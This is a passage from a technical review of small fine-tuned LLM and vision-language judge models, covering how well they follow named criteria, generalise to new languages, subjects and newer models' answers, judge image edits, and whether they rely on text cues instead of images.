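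Adapting the prompt to the criterion made little difference on most tests. The researchers ran Auto-J and Prometheus on three hallucination tests and a toxicity test, using both an adapted prompt and each judge's original general prompt. Both judges were more accurate with the general prompt on all four tests, by 0.3 to 4.1 points. On safety comparisons, however, the adapted prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, a large exception to the paper's summary that performance stayed roughly the same. This shows that Auto-J could still respond to changes in its instructions.

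The experiment also can't show that fine-tuning removed an ability, because the researchers didn't test the base models on the unfamiliar formats. LLaMA and Vicuna, the old models these judges were fine-tuned from, may never have handled those formats well.

*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) includes that comparison in a later experiment with a newer text model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately for each of six yes-or-no criteria, including hallucination and correctness. They varied the training format but always tested on single answers. The table gives macro F1, a score that accounts for missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the two verdicts.

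| Training | Macro F1 on single answers |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Single answers only | 87.9 |
| Separate pairwise and pointwise judges, merged | 86.6 |
| Both formats together | 90.4 |

Training on pairs didn't damage the model's ability to judge single answers, but it improved that ability only about a tenth as much as pointwise training did. The researchers trained small add-on matrices, called LoRA adapters, mostly on rationales the student had written itself, and both choices may limit forgetting. By contrast, ChartJudge-2B, the closest vision-language case, lost the ability to judge in whichever format its training left out.

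Training on pointwise and pairwise examples together gave the best result, 2.5 points above pointwise training alone. To make the pairs, a model rewrote each answer so that it deserved the opposite verdict, and a second model checked the pair in both orders. Unlike unrelated single answers, the two answers in a pair are meant to differ only in the quality that decides the label. Some of the gain may come from having more examples. Merging did worse than pointwise training alone, even with the best mixing weight for each criterion.

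A judge that can both score answers and compare them directly may still contradict itself, for instance by giving answer A the higher score and then choosing B. *FairJudge* (2026) calls this a common failure and trains its judge to keep the two verdicts consistent. LLaVA-Critic was trained on both formats, but *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) reports that its scores are noisy, even though it uses the whole scale.

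### Multi-Crit: one pair of answers, several verdicts

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how small vision-language judges handle changes of criterion. The benchmark has 425 image prompts, each with two answers, and 1,425 human judgments on individual criteria. The lead author, Tianyi Xiong, also led the work on LLaVA-Critic, one of the judges tested.

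The prompts include 299 open-ended requests, such as for a caption, and 126 reasoning problems with a checkable answer. Each group has its own five criteria. The criteria for open-ended answers are completeness, visual grounding (whether the answer refers to details in the image), factual accuracy, expressiveness and clarity. Nine doctoral students in computer science judged the answers, with three judgments per item, and the researchers kept only items without opposing votes.

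The researchers selected pairs that were hard to judge. They mostly kept pairs with answers of similar length, and for reasoning problems they required both answers to be right or both wrong. They also discarded pairs on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all agreed about overall quality, and favoured pairs on which human verdicts differed between criteria. Verdicts conflict this way on 69% of the open-ended prompts and 87% of the reasoning prompts. They probably conflict less often on ordinary pairs, so these results overstate how much ignoring the criterion would hurt a judge in everyday use.

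Each judge sees one criterion at a time and is told to ignore everything else. In an invented example of the scoring, answer A describes a market stall in rich detail but mentions a dog that isn't there, while answer B is shorter, vaguer and correct.

| Criterion | People | Judge P | Judge Q | Judge R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A | A | A | B |
| Visual grounding | A | A | B | B |
| Clarity | A | A | A | B |
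| Factual accuracy | B | A | B | A |

Judges P and Q are each right on three of the four criteria, so accuracy can't separate them. Xiong and colleagues add these measures:

- **Pluralistic accuracy** is the share of prompts on which the judge gets every criterion right. All three judges score 0 here.
- **Trade-off sensitivity** covers only prompts on which people's verdicts conflict. A judge gets credit if it gives different verdicts for at least one pair of conflicting criteria. Judge P scores 0, while Q and R score 1, even though R is wrong about everything.
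- **Conflict matching rate** is the share of conflicting criterion pairs on which the judge gets both verdicts right. Here factual accuracy conflicts with each of the other three criteria. Judge Q gets two of these three pairs right and scores 2/3, while P and R score 0.

As a baseline for these measures, a judge that flips a coin for each criterion would match 25% of conflicts. With k criteria, its trade-off sensitivity would be 1 − 2^(1−k), or 75% for three criteria, because it misses a trade-off only when all its verdicts are the same. High trade-off sensitivity is therefore not proof of skill, but a low value suggests that the judge repeats one overall preference for every criterion.

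A judge that always repeats one preference would score 0 on both conflict measures but could still do well on pluralistic accuracy. On the 93 open-ended prompts without a conflict, one correct preference is right for every criterion, so it could reach 31%. GPT-4o scores 31.4%, and o4-mini, the best judge, scores 32.8%. Conflict matching is more informative. GPT-4o matches 44.9% of conflicts on open-ended prompts and o4-mini matches 65.8% on reasoning, so strong judges do respond to the criterion, but far from reliably.

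### Fine-tuned judges against their base models

The table compares four fine-tuned judges with their base models on the open-ended prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Mean criterion accuracy | Factual accuracy | Visual grounding | All criteria right | Trade-offs noticed | Conflicts matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B (base) | 50.6 | 43.1 | 48.8 | 11.5 | 37.9 | 12.8 |
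| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 45.7 | 29.8 | 47.3 | 11.7 | 43.2 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 54.4 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 9.4 | 36.1 | 17.3 |
| R1-Reward-7B | 55.8 | 49.7 | 60.7 | 17.7 | 45.6 | 20.4 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 55.2 | 52.5 | 52.2 | 18.1 | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1-7B | 55.7 | 47.0 | 57.6 | 18.4 | 39.3 | 18.0 |

LLaVA-Critic's correct verdicts on factual accuracy fell from 78 to 54 out of 181, a drop of 13 percentage points. That is too large to dismiss as chance, and the resulting 29.8% is far below the 50% that guessing would give. Completeness was the only criterion on which LLaVA-Critic improved, and it is one of the criteria that most often conflict with factual accuracy, because longer descriptions leave more room for mistakes. A judge that picks the fuller answer whatever the prompt asks would show this pattern.

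Other explanations are possible. LLaVA-Critic also learned to declare ties, which would count as errors here, and the paper doesn't report how many of its errors were ties or unreadable replies. The researchers adapted the prompt to each fine-tuned judge's usual format, which should have limited such failures. On the reasoning prompts, LLaVA-Critic's result for factual accuracy rose instead, from 29.3% to 43.1%, but the gain was only 8 verdicts out of 58.

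UnifiedReward is the clearest example of a judge ignoring the criterion. Its pluralistic accuracy is almost twice its base model's, but it detects fewer than half as many trade-offs. It would explain both changes if the model has become better at picking the stronger answer overall and picks that answer for nearly every criterion. On the reasoning prompts, its trade-off sensitivity fell even further, from 66.1% to 22.0%.

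Training helped most consistently on visual grounding. All three judges built on Qwen2.5-VL improved on both open-ended and reasoning prompts. R1-Reward gained 9 points on open-ended prompts and 11 on reasoning, and LLaVA-Critic-R1 gained 6 on each. UnifiedReward gained 17 points on reasoning but only half a point, or one verdict, on open-ended prompts. LLaVA-Critic gained 2.5 points on reasoning and lost 1.5 on open-ended prompts. An overall preference for answers that describe the image would produce similar gains without any better grasp of the criterion.

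Xiong and colleagues attribute the problem to training on overall preferences with a limited range of prompts. This fits the mechanism described above, but they didn't test it by training a judge on varied criteria. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because people supplied some of LLaVA-Critic's training verdicts and the benchmark doesn't separate the other three judges by the source of their labels. Human labels can produce a bias towards overall quality as easily as a commercial teacher's labels can.

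A better base model would have helped more than any of this training. InternVL3-8B, an open model of similar size with no special training as a judge, reached 61.6% mean accuracy on open-ended prompts and matched 30.3% of conflicts.

### Whether judges use a named criterion at all

Computer vision papers often show the outputs of competing methods side by side and claim that their own method is best at something, such as preserving thin structures. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) turns such claims into 309 multiple-choice questions, each naming one criterion. The judge sees two to four outputs without the methods' names, and the correct answer is the output that the original paper claimed was best. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of 21 judges, at 68.6%, compared with 32.2% for guessing.

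The researchers then asked six of the judges "Which output is better overall?" instead. The judges kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy. In this run, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 70.9% to 63.8% and GPT-5.3-codex from 61.2% to 52.4%. The losses for three of the other judges were too small to distinguish from chance.

This is only limited evidence that the judge ignores criteria. Even a judge that followed the criterion perfectly could keep much of its accuracy without it, because the winner is always the paper's own method or a variant of it, which is often better in other respects too. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that a direct test would need two criteria that favour different outputs in the same comparison. *Multi-Crit* includes such conflicts, and the strongest judges it tests respond to them.

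VisionQ-Judge, a small judge from the same project, helps test whether naming criteria in training is enough. The researchers trained it from Gemma-4-E4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, using direct preference optimisation on 2,687 questions. Its labels come from the claims in the papers, so it isn't a distilled judge. On 538 questions from unseen papers, its accuracy rose from 50.4% to 61.0%, which the test couldn't distinguish from GPT-5.5's 64.9%. Most of the gain came from showing each training question with its options in several orders, and without that step accuracy rose by only 2 points.

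The researchers then changed the wording of the questions to see whether the answers changed. The table compares answers to each altered question with answers to the original. Accuracies differ slightly from those above because the researchers ran this test differently.

| Question | Gemma-4-E4B: answers changed | Accuracy | VisionQ-Judge: answers changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original criterion | | 49.1 | | 58.9 |
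| Same criterion, reworded | 15.4 | 52.4 | 9.7 | 62.5 |
| No criterion | 21.6 | 53.2 | 14.7 | 60.2 |
| Criterion of another type | 27.1 | 47.4 | 20.6 | 55.6 |

Rewording alone changes some answers, so the effect of the criterion is the difference between the last row and the reworded question. That difference is about 12 points for the base model and 11 for VisionQ-Judge. Training made the judge more accurate and more consistent, but no more responsive to the criterion. The judge was also slightly more accurate with no criterion than with the original one.

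In another experiment, the researchers blocked information about the image from reaching the part of the model that processes the criterion sentence. The probability of the chosen answer fell by at most 3.7%. In ordinary questions about images, blocking the question in the same way lowered that probability by 25% to 35%.

A likely explanation for this result is that the label hardly depended on the criterion. The paper's own method won whichever criterion was in the question, so a student could learn to recognise the best-looking output and ignore the rest of the prompt. A lack of variety in the criteria can't explain the result, because VisionQ-Judge was trained on dozens of them.

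### Unreadable replies and wrong verdicts

When a judge fails on a new prompt, it may give no usable verdict or a clear but wrong one. *VisionQ* and the chart tests of ChartJudge-2B count both as errors, although a judge whose errors are mostly unreadable replies may need only a better prompt. Measuring accuracy on just the readable replies separates the two cases, but the result will be too high if hard comparisons produce more unreadable replies.

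Judges commonly give unreadable replies when the prompt template is new to them. *CompassJudger-1* (2024) tested text judges and reports that many failed to follow the prompt templates of some test sets. Developers can often fix this without retraining by restricting the output to the allowed verdicts. They can also keep the format the judge was trained on and convert the result, as Huang and colleagues did when they had Prometheus score each answer separately. If neither works, they can add examples of the new format to the training data.

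Forcing a judge to give a verdict turns its refusals into guesses. When Vu and colleagues replaced the images with blank tiles, two of the Gemma judges declined to answer 7.1% and 8.7% of the questions. This was sensible, but the benchmark counted it as an error. A developer who restricts the output should include an option such as "cannot tell" and count how often the judge uses it.

A parser can't fix a well-formed verdict on the wrong criterion. The remedy most consistent with the evidence is to train on pairs of answers whose label changes with the criterion. If A wins on completeness and B wins on factual accuracy, and the training set includes both judgments, a student that ignores the criterion can get at most half of these examples right. Such pairs take work to find, and the teacher has to judge each criterion well. A developer who needs only a few criteria can instead train a separate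 adapter for each one, as Zangooei and colleagues did, and select the adapter in software so that the student doesn't have to infer which criterion applies.

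## What happens with new subjects, new languages and newer models

A judge can fail on new material even when its answer format and criterion stay the same. A small student model may be unable to read the material, such as a molecular diagram or a question in Kazakh. Fine-tuning may have damaged an ability that the base model had. The answers being judged may also differ from those the student trained on, because newer models make different mistakes and write in a different style.

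A student that can't read the new material needs a better base model. One damaged by fine-tuning needs lighter or more varied fine-tuning, and one that has only seen answers from older models needs to train on answers from newer models. A developer can find out which remedy applies by testing the student and its base model on both familiar and new material. The accuracies below are invented for illustration. They are for comparisons without ties, so guessing gives 50%.

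| Material | Base model | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 60 | 80 |
| New subject P | 58 | 50 |
| New subject Q | 52 | 53 |
| New subject R | 57 | 70 |

On subject P, the student does worse than its base model, so fine-tuning probably hurt it. On Q, neither model does much better than guessing. If a larger model does well on the same pairs, the small ones probably can't perceive the material. On R, the student is ten points below its familiar level but still 13 above its base model, so about two thirds of the gain from training carried over. To isolate the effect of new answers, the developer has to keep the same images and questions and change only the model that writes the answers.

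ChartJudge-2B scored 31 points below its base model on molecular images, which resembles the case of subject P. WebJudge-7B lost recall on a second benchmark, but this result is harder to classify because both the tasks and the agents changed.

### Judging in 25 languages

In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models as judges in English and 24 other languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Polish. Kazakh is the only one they class as low-resource. They used Gemini 3 Pro to translate the questions and answers from VL-RewardBench and the OpenCQA chart test, and left the images unchanged. This gave more than 60,000 answer pairs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to return its choice and a reason as JSON. Unreadable replies counted as wrong.

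The table gives accuracy in percent on VL-RewardBench.

| Judge | Average of 25 languages | English | Kazakh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.3 | 81.7 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.2 | 62.9 | 58.5 |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 58.8 | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 54.3 | 55.5 | 50.5 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 49.5 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

For the general models, the choice of model matters more than the language. Qwen3-VL-8B loses 4.4 points between English and Kazakh but trails GPT-5 by 19 points even in English. Nobody had fine-tuned these general models as judges, so their losses in Kazakh probably reflect weaker comprehension.

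Translation quality has a large effect too. When the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did the translating, Qwen3-VL-32B's average fell from 68.8% to 58.1%. A developer who tests a judge on data translated by a weak model could easily blame the judge for low scores that the translations caused.

LLaVA-Critic-7B, the only specialised judge in the comparison, gets only 50.1% even in English, so language isn't its problem. Laskar and colleagues take its low accuracy as a sign of poor generalisation, but only 69.3% of its replies had the required format. If the parser rejected all the others, about 71% of the readable verdicts were correct, slightly above Qwen3-VL-32B's overall accuracy. The true figure could be lower, because the parser may have recovered verdicts from some badly formatted replies.

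The chart pairs also suggest a format problem. In English, LLaVA-Critic-7B matched the reference verdict on 56.0% of them, compared with 79.5% on OpenCQA in the earlier chart study, which used answers from the same two models. The prompt had changed, and GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B as the reference judge. But if 30.7% of LLaVA-Critic-7B's replies were unreadable, as on VL-RewardBench, that alone would reduce an accuracy of 81% to 56%. The researchers report format adherence only for VL-RewardBench, and they didn't test LLaVA-Critic's base model, so the experiment can't show whether fine-tuning did any damage.

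Laskar and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on more than 100,000 pairs from Multimodal RewardBench, counting each language separately. The labels came with the benchmark, so this isn't distillation from a commercial judge. The model learned to output only a verdict. On VL-RewardBench, it beat the untrained model by 14% when both gave only a verdict, and by 10% when the untrained model also gave a reason. If these are percentage points, accuracy rose to about 72%, above that of Qwen3-VL-32B, which is four times larger.

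This is a large gain for fairly simple training, and it carried over to a different set of pairs. However, the researchers don't report the gain for each language or compare it with training on the English pairs alone, so the gain may have little to do with languages, and the model may mostly have learned to judge better in general.

### Answers from newer models

The most careful test on answers from newer models covers only text. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers, mainly from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems. They divided the models that answered them into an older group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a newer group, which solved 42% to 50%.

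Every pair contains a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so a judge can't do well by recognising the better model's style. The older and newer test sets have the same questions. A third comparison keeps the answering models fixed and tests the judge both on training questions with new answers and on questions that weren't in its training set.

For the training data, GPT-4o judged each pair several times, and the researchers used the known answers to separate its correct judgments from its incorrect ones. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B in three ways:

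- imitating the correct judgments
- direct preference optimisation, with correct judgments preferred to incorrect ones
- both losses together

A judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the right answer in both orders, so independent coin flips would score 25%.

The table gives changes in this accuracy on DeepScaleR, in percentage points, averaged over the three judges. The first two columns of figures are for judges trained on older answers. The last two show the effect of training on newer answers instead. All columns except the one for unseen questions use only questions absent from training.

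| Training | Newer answers instead of older | Unseen questions instead of seen | Retrained, on newer answers | Retrained, on older answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.5 | −0.7 | | |
| Imitation | −3.0 | −3.0 | +1.1 | −2.3 |
| Preference optimisation | −3.4 | −5.7 | +5.2 | −0.4 |
| Both | −4.3 | −5.0 | +5.8 | −0.6 |

All nine judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that such judges are not future-proof, but the untrained models lost about as much, which suggests that newer models' answers are harder to judge. When a stronger model gets a problem wrong, its mistake is probably subtler. The comparison is rough, since the untrained models score closer to chance and their scores have less room to fall.

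The gain from retraining is a better measure of how much old training data lowers a judge's performance. It is small with imitation and larger with the other two methods, reaching 7.6 points for Ministral-8B with both losses. (The paper's text gives 7.6 points for Mistral-24B with preference optimisation, but the gain is 4.4 in its full scores.) Retraining does little harm on older answers, where the change for individual judges ranged from a 3.3-point drop to a 2.1-point gain.

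New questions lowered scores more on average than new answers did. Mistral-24B, trained on newer answers with both losses, scored 81.3% on questions it had seen and 71.1% on unseen ones. The untrained models scored about the same on both sets, so the trained judges must have learned something specific to the questions, perhaps their solutions. This helps a developer who always evaluates on the same questions, but a validation set that pairs training questions with new answers will overstate how well the judge does on new questions.

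Losses were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Newer answers lowered accuracy there by 0.1 to 1.8 points, and retraining raised it by 1.3 to 4.4 points.

Singh and colleagues also tried updating an existing judge with one more pass over newer answers, using preference optimisation. They recommend this as a balanced compromise, but only Llama-3.1-8B improved noticeably. Mistral-24B's accuracy on newer answers rose only from 65.4% to 66.1%, compared with 69.7% when it was trained on newer answers from the start, and Ministral-8B's didn't improve at all. For both, the gap between older and newer answers narrowed mainly because accuracy on the older ones fell. Retraining from the base model seems worth the extra computation.

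This suggests that a small vision-language student trained on last year's answers would lose only a few points. A freshly trained judge would probably lose some of those points too. If the student learned by imitation, as most distilled judges do, training on new answers alone may recover only about a point, and moving to a newer base model could be a better use of effort.

If an older teacher misses subtle mistakes in newer models' answers, relabelling with that teacher will train the student to miss them too. Singh and colleagues avoided this further risk by checking GPT-4o's verdicts against known answers, but most developers keep whatever the teacher decides.

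### Specialised judges of image edits

Image editing tests judges on both new tasks and new outputs. The judge sees a source image, an instruction such as "remove the people behind me", and the edited result. *EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained such judges from Qwen2.5-VL models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 supplied the scores and reasons, so EditScore is a distilled judge, although two later papers that test it describe its labels as human. *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used more than 200,000 preference pairs labeled by trained human annotators, and its judge outputs scores from a scoring head.

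*Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) tests both judges on 2,251 pairs of edits from 36 tasks. Some tasks are ordinary, such as changing a background, while others require finding an optimal path or predicting a chemical reaction. In many pairs, both edits come from the same editing model, as they would during reinforcement learning. Five annotators had to agree on each preference.

The table gives accuracy in percent. Instruction awareness covers whether the edit does what the user asked, including any knowledge this requires. Visual consistency covers whether everything else stayed the same.

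| Judge | Source of judge labels | Instruction awareness | Visual consistency | Visual quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 42.7 | 21.7 | 31.5 | 36.2 |
| EditScore from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4.1 | 50.9 | 41.6 | 58.9 | 49.1 |
| EditReward from Qwen2.5-VL-7B | People | 55.2 | | 63.7 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 56.5 | 25.4 | 34.5 | 46.5 |
| EditScore from Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-4.1 (presumably) | 57.4 | 52.2 | 56.2 | 55.9 |
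| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | None | 76.2 | 48.6 | 49.0 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | | 74.7 | 48.5 | 53.4 | 66.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | | 83.2 | 60.0 | 44.6 | 74.3 |

Both versions of EditScore beat their base models on every criterion, so these results show no sign that fine-tuning did damage. The base models score far below 50% on consistency and quality, probably because they often give both images the same score, so some of the improvement may just come from fewer ties.

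The better EditScore student matches or slightly exceeds GPT-4.1 on consistency and quality but trails it by 17 points on instruction awareness. Training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on that criterion by only one point. Many of the instruction awareness tasks need knowledge or reasoning that a small model may lack and is unlikely to learn from GPT-4.1's scores for ordinary edits. The visual quality results are less certain because they apparently come from fewer than 150 pairs, since most of them are multiples of 1/146 or 1/148.

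EditReward leads the EditScore version with the same base model by four to five points on the two criteria they share. This is mild evidence in favor of human labels, but the judges also differ in training data and output format. EditReward's average omits visual consistency, usually one of the harder criteria, so it isn't comparable with the other averages.

Qwen3.5-9B was not specially trained to judge image edits, yet it beats every specialised judge in the table and matches GPT-4.1. Its lead depends on reasoning, without which it averages 53.5%, below the newer EditScore. Reasoning makes the output longer on every call, which reduces the savings that motivate a small judge.

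The prompt matters about as much as the training. On tasks with one input image, replacing EditScore's prompt with the benchmark's own raised the score of untrained Qwen3-VL-8B by about 13 points. EditScore's training raised the same model's score by 9 points on the full benchmark.

### Showing the candidates together

In *EditAgent*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined more closely how accuracy depends on the type of edit. They built 600 sets covering 30 edit types, each with a source image, an instruction and two to four candidate edits. Five professional Photoshop editors marked which candidates were usable. A judge's score is how often its top choice is usable, measured on 515 sets with at least one usable candidate. Choosing at random would score 59.3%.

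EditScore reached 74.8% with 72 billion parameters and 73.2% with 8 billion. EditReward reached 71.5%, about the same as Qwen3.8-27B, a general model that scored each edit separately and reached 71.6%. No judge was best on every kind of edit. CLIP-I, which measures how similar the edited image is to the source without using the instruction, was the best method for changes to brightness or colour and for enhancements such as sharpening, because good edits of these kinds change the image little. It did no better than chance on style and geometry edits, which have to change the image visibly.

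The researchers then showed Qwen3.8-27B all the candidates in one prompt. In a further test, they added a verification record for each candidate, with close-ups, a map of what had changed, and measurements of properties such as brightness.

| Kind of edit | Each candidate alone | Together | Together, with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style and effects | 84.4 | 87.1 | 87.6 |
| Content | 81.7 | 87.1 | 86.4 |
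| Scene | 67.5 | 72.0 | 81.9 |
| Brightness and colour | 54.2 | 47.2 | 64.4 |
| Geometry | 66.4 | 78.6 | 81.4 |
| Enhancement | 65.0 | 36.8 | 80.3 |
| All | 71.6 | 73.6 | 81.3 |

Seeing the candidates together helped the judge on four kinds of edit but hurt it badly on enhancement, perhaps because it favours the candidate that looks most different from the source. That choice is often wrong when the user asked only for less blur. The measurements corrected the problem.

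The effect was much larger on the benchmark that Luo and colleagues built for EditScore. Qwen3.8-27B picked the better of two edits 72.1% of the time when it scored them separately and 85.9% when it saw both. EditScore-72B reached 70.3% with a single run and 76.3% with its scores averaged over four runs. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 65.9% and 72.7%. Xu and colleagues conclude that what a judge sees can matter more than how it was trained. EditScore can't benefit from seeing both edits because it was trained to take only one at a time.

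Ties may inflate this result. The separate scores are whole numbers, so two candidates can easily tie, and the benchmark counts a tie as wrong. If 28% of the pairs had tied, replacing each tie with a coin flip would have produced the whole 14-point gain. Xu and colleagues don't report how many pairs tied. On their own 515 sets, where tied candidates share the credit, showing the candidates together added only 2 points.

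When given the records, all seven general models matched EditScore-72B on those sets, scoring 75.6% to 82.8%. None did without them, even with the candidates side by side. The lowest score with the records came from a model that activates only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time. The specialised judges didn't receive the records, so the test doesn't show that a general model would still do better if both had them.

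Direct comparison and specialised training can also work together. In *GEditBench v2*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained PVC-Judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, to decide which of two edits better preserves what should stay the same. Its training labels came from image-similarity measurements inside and outside the edited region for local edits, and from a vision-language judge for global edits. PVC-Judge agreed with experts on 81.8% of pairs, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.1. This result covers only one narrow criterion, and the same researchers built the test, whose edit types overlap heavily with those in training.

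## Whether the student judges the image or relies on cues in the text

A student can agree with its teacher on familiar material without using the picture if something in the text predicts the teacher's verdict. For example, weaker models may hedge more, write less or format their answers differently. If the teacher checks the picture and usually prefers the stronger model's answer, the student can learn to recognise that model's style instead of checking the picture.

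Suppose a teacher compares answers from two models. One confidently states what it sees ("The sign says Elm Street"), while the other hedges ("The sign appears to name a street"). The teacher picks the confident answer in 80 of 100 pairs, so a student that always picks the confident answer agrees with the teacher 80% of the time. The developer then uses the student to compare two newer models. One hedges when it is unsure, while the other states its guesses as facts. The teacher now picks the confident answer in 20 of 100 pairs, so the student's agreement drops to 20%.

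Most students would probably use the cue and, to some extent, the picture. The table gives the expected agreement, in percent, of three invented students, assuming that a student's ability to read a pair is unrelated to the cue.

| Student | Familiar pairs | Familiar pairs, no image | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the cue | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Reads the image correctly on half the pairs, follows the cue on the rest | 90 | 80 | 60 |
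| Reads the image correctly on half the pairs, guesses on the rest | 75 | 50 | 75 |

The student that guesses scores lowest on familiar pairs but highest when the cue reverses. Removing the image lowers the mixed student's score by only 10 points, even though that student uses the image on half the pairs. A small drop therefore shows that the text predicts the labels well, but not that the judge never uses the image.

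As with a named criterion, training rewards a student for using the picture only to the extent that the text leaves the verdict uncertain. Without any cue in the text, reading the picture can lower the average cross-entropy on the verdict by up to 0.69. That maximum falls to 0.50 if a cue predicts 80% of the labels, and to 0.03 if it predicts 99.5%.

### Judges trained without images

Some preference datasets do contain cues that strong. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) built judges with scoring heads on InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, and trained them on three sets of answer pairs. VLFeedback is the closest to distillation because its preferences come from an AI model. In POVID, the worse answers are standard answers with invented details added. The table gives each judge's accuracy in percent on held-out pairs from the dataset it was trained on.

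| Training | Testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| With images | Text only | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| Text only | Text only | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

Judges that never received an image came within 2 points of judges that did on every dataset. Answer length explains little of this, because the text-only judges stayed highly accurate after the researchers balanced answer lengths. In POVID, the details added to the worse answer often have nothing to do with the question, which seems to make that answer identifiable from the text alone.

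On the two datasets they hadn't trained on, the judges trained with images averaged 68.1%, down from 91.4% on their own. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the drop alone doesn't prove that text cues caused it. Better evidence comes from a second experiment, in which Li and colleagues trained a text-only judge alongside the main one and weighted each training pair by

$$w = \frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{text}} + L_{\text{main}}}$$

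where the two terms are the judges' losses on that pair. If the main judge's loss is 0.5, a pair with a text-only loss of 2.0 gets a weight of 0.80, and one with a text-only loss of 0.1 gets 0.17. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the text is misleading. Accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets rose to 78.5%, while accuracy on the familiar ones fell by only about a point. The data hadn't changed, so reliance on text cues probably caused a good part of the original drop.

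A teacher can also rely on cues in the text and pass this weakness on to the student. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from two benchmarks for judges. The accuracy of GPT-4o, LLaVA-Critic's main teacher, fell only from 66.5% to 65.5% on MLLM-as-a-Judge and from 61.1% to 57.9% on VL-RewardBench.

The models tended to choose the answer with more detail and explanation. In one example, the question was about the name of a park. Answer A correctly stated that no name is visible, while answer B gave a made-up name and placed it on a bench. The judge chose B, although the same model, when given the question directly, answered that the picture doesn't show the name.

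On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of pairs when people preferred the more informative answer and on 26.3% when they preferred the other one. GPT-4o also labeled which answers were more informative, which may exaggerate its gap, but Gemini 2.5 Flash has a gap of 41 points on the same labels. People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs, so always choosing it would beat GPT-4o's overall accuracy of 66.5% without using the image. Favoring more informative answers may also explain some of the gains in visual grounding on *Multi-Crit*.

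### A cue that made judges look almost perfect

The most thorough test of a cue learned through fine-tuning covers only text, and its labels are not a commercial model's verdicts on images. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained judges to find the step at which an AI agent went wrong. They used 311 records of ALFAgent playing a text game. The benchmark's developers planted an error in one of the 30 steps in each record, and the label is that step's number.

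Planting the errors accidentally revealed their location. In 310 of the 311 records, the faulty step is the last one with any written reasoning from the agent. A rule that always picks the last step with reasoning is therefore right 99.7% of the time, regardless of what the reasoning says.

Xu and Gao fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, twice each, and tested them on records from tasks absent from their training data. The four resulting judges all scored at least 99.7%, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. The researchers then changed the text around the error but left the error unchanged. The table gives accuracy in percent.

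| Records | 1.5B, first run | 1.5B, second run | 8B, first run | 8B, second run | 8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 51.4 |
| Plausible reasoning added to the steps after the error | 2.3 | 0.6 | 64.0 | 68.8 | 46.9 |
| Generic sentence added to the steps after the error | 70.4 | 40.5 | 86.5 | 98.4 | 50.5 |
| Same sentence added to the steps before the error | | 100.0 | | 99.7 | 53.1 |

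The added reasoning lowered the untrained model's score by only 4.5 points, so it didn't make the task much harder. Placing the generic sentence before the error didn't lower scores, so its position mattered more than its wording. Rewording the faulty step didn't lower the trained judges' scores either. They had evidently learned to use the point where the reasoning stops as a cue.

The 8-billion-parameter judges still beat their base model by 17 to 22 points after the reasoning was in place, so they had also learned something else, possibly just a different cue in the text. A simple word-frequency classifier that reads each step in isolation finds the error in all 311 original records and in 91% of the altered ones.

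If the judges had picked the last step with reasoning, their answers would have moved to step 30, where the reasoning now ended, but at most 8.4% did. The other wrong answers were at other steps after the error. A developer who checked only whether the verdicts followed the cue would therefore have missed the problem, but measuring accuracy after the change reveals it.

A cue this reliable is unusual, and the experiment doesn't show how heavily a vision-language student would depend on a weaker one. But POVID shows that image datasets can contain cues almost as reliable.

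### Black images, wrong images and wrong questions

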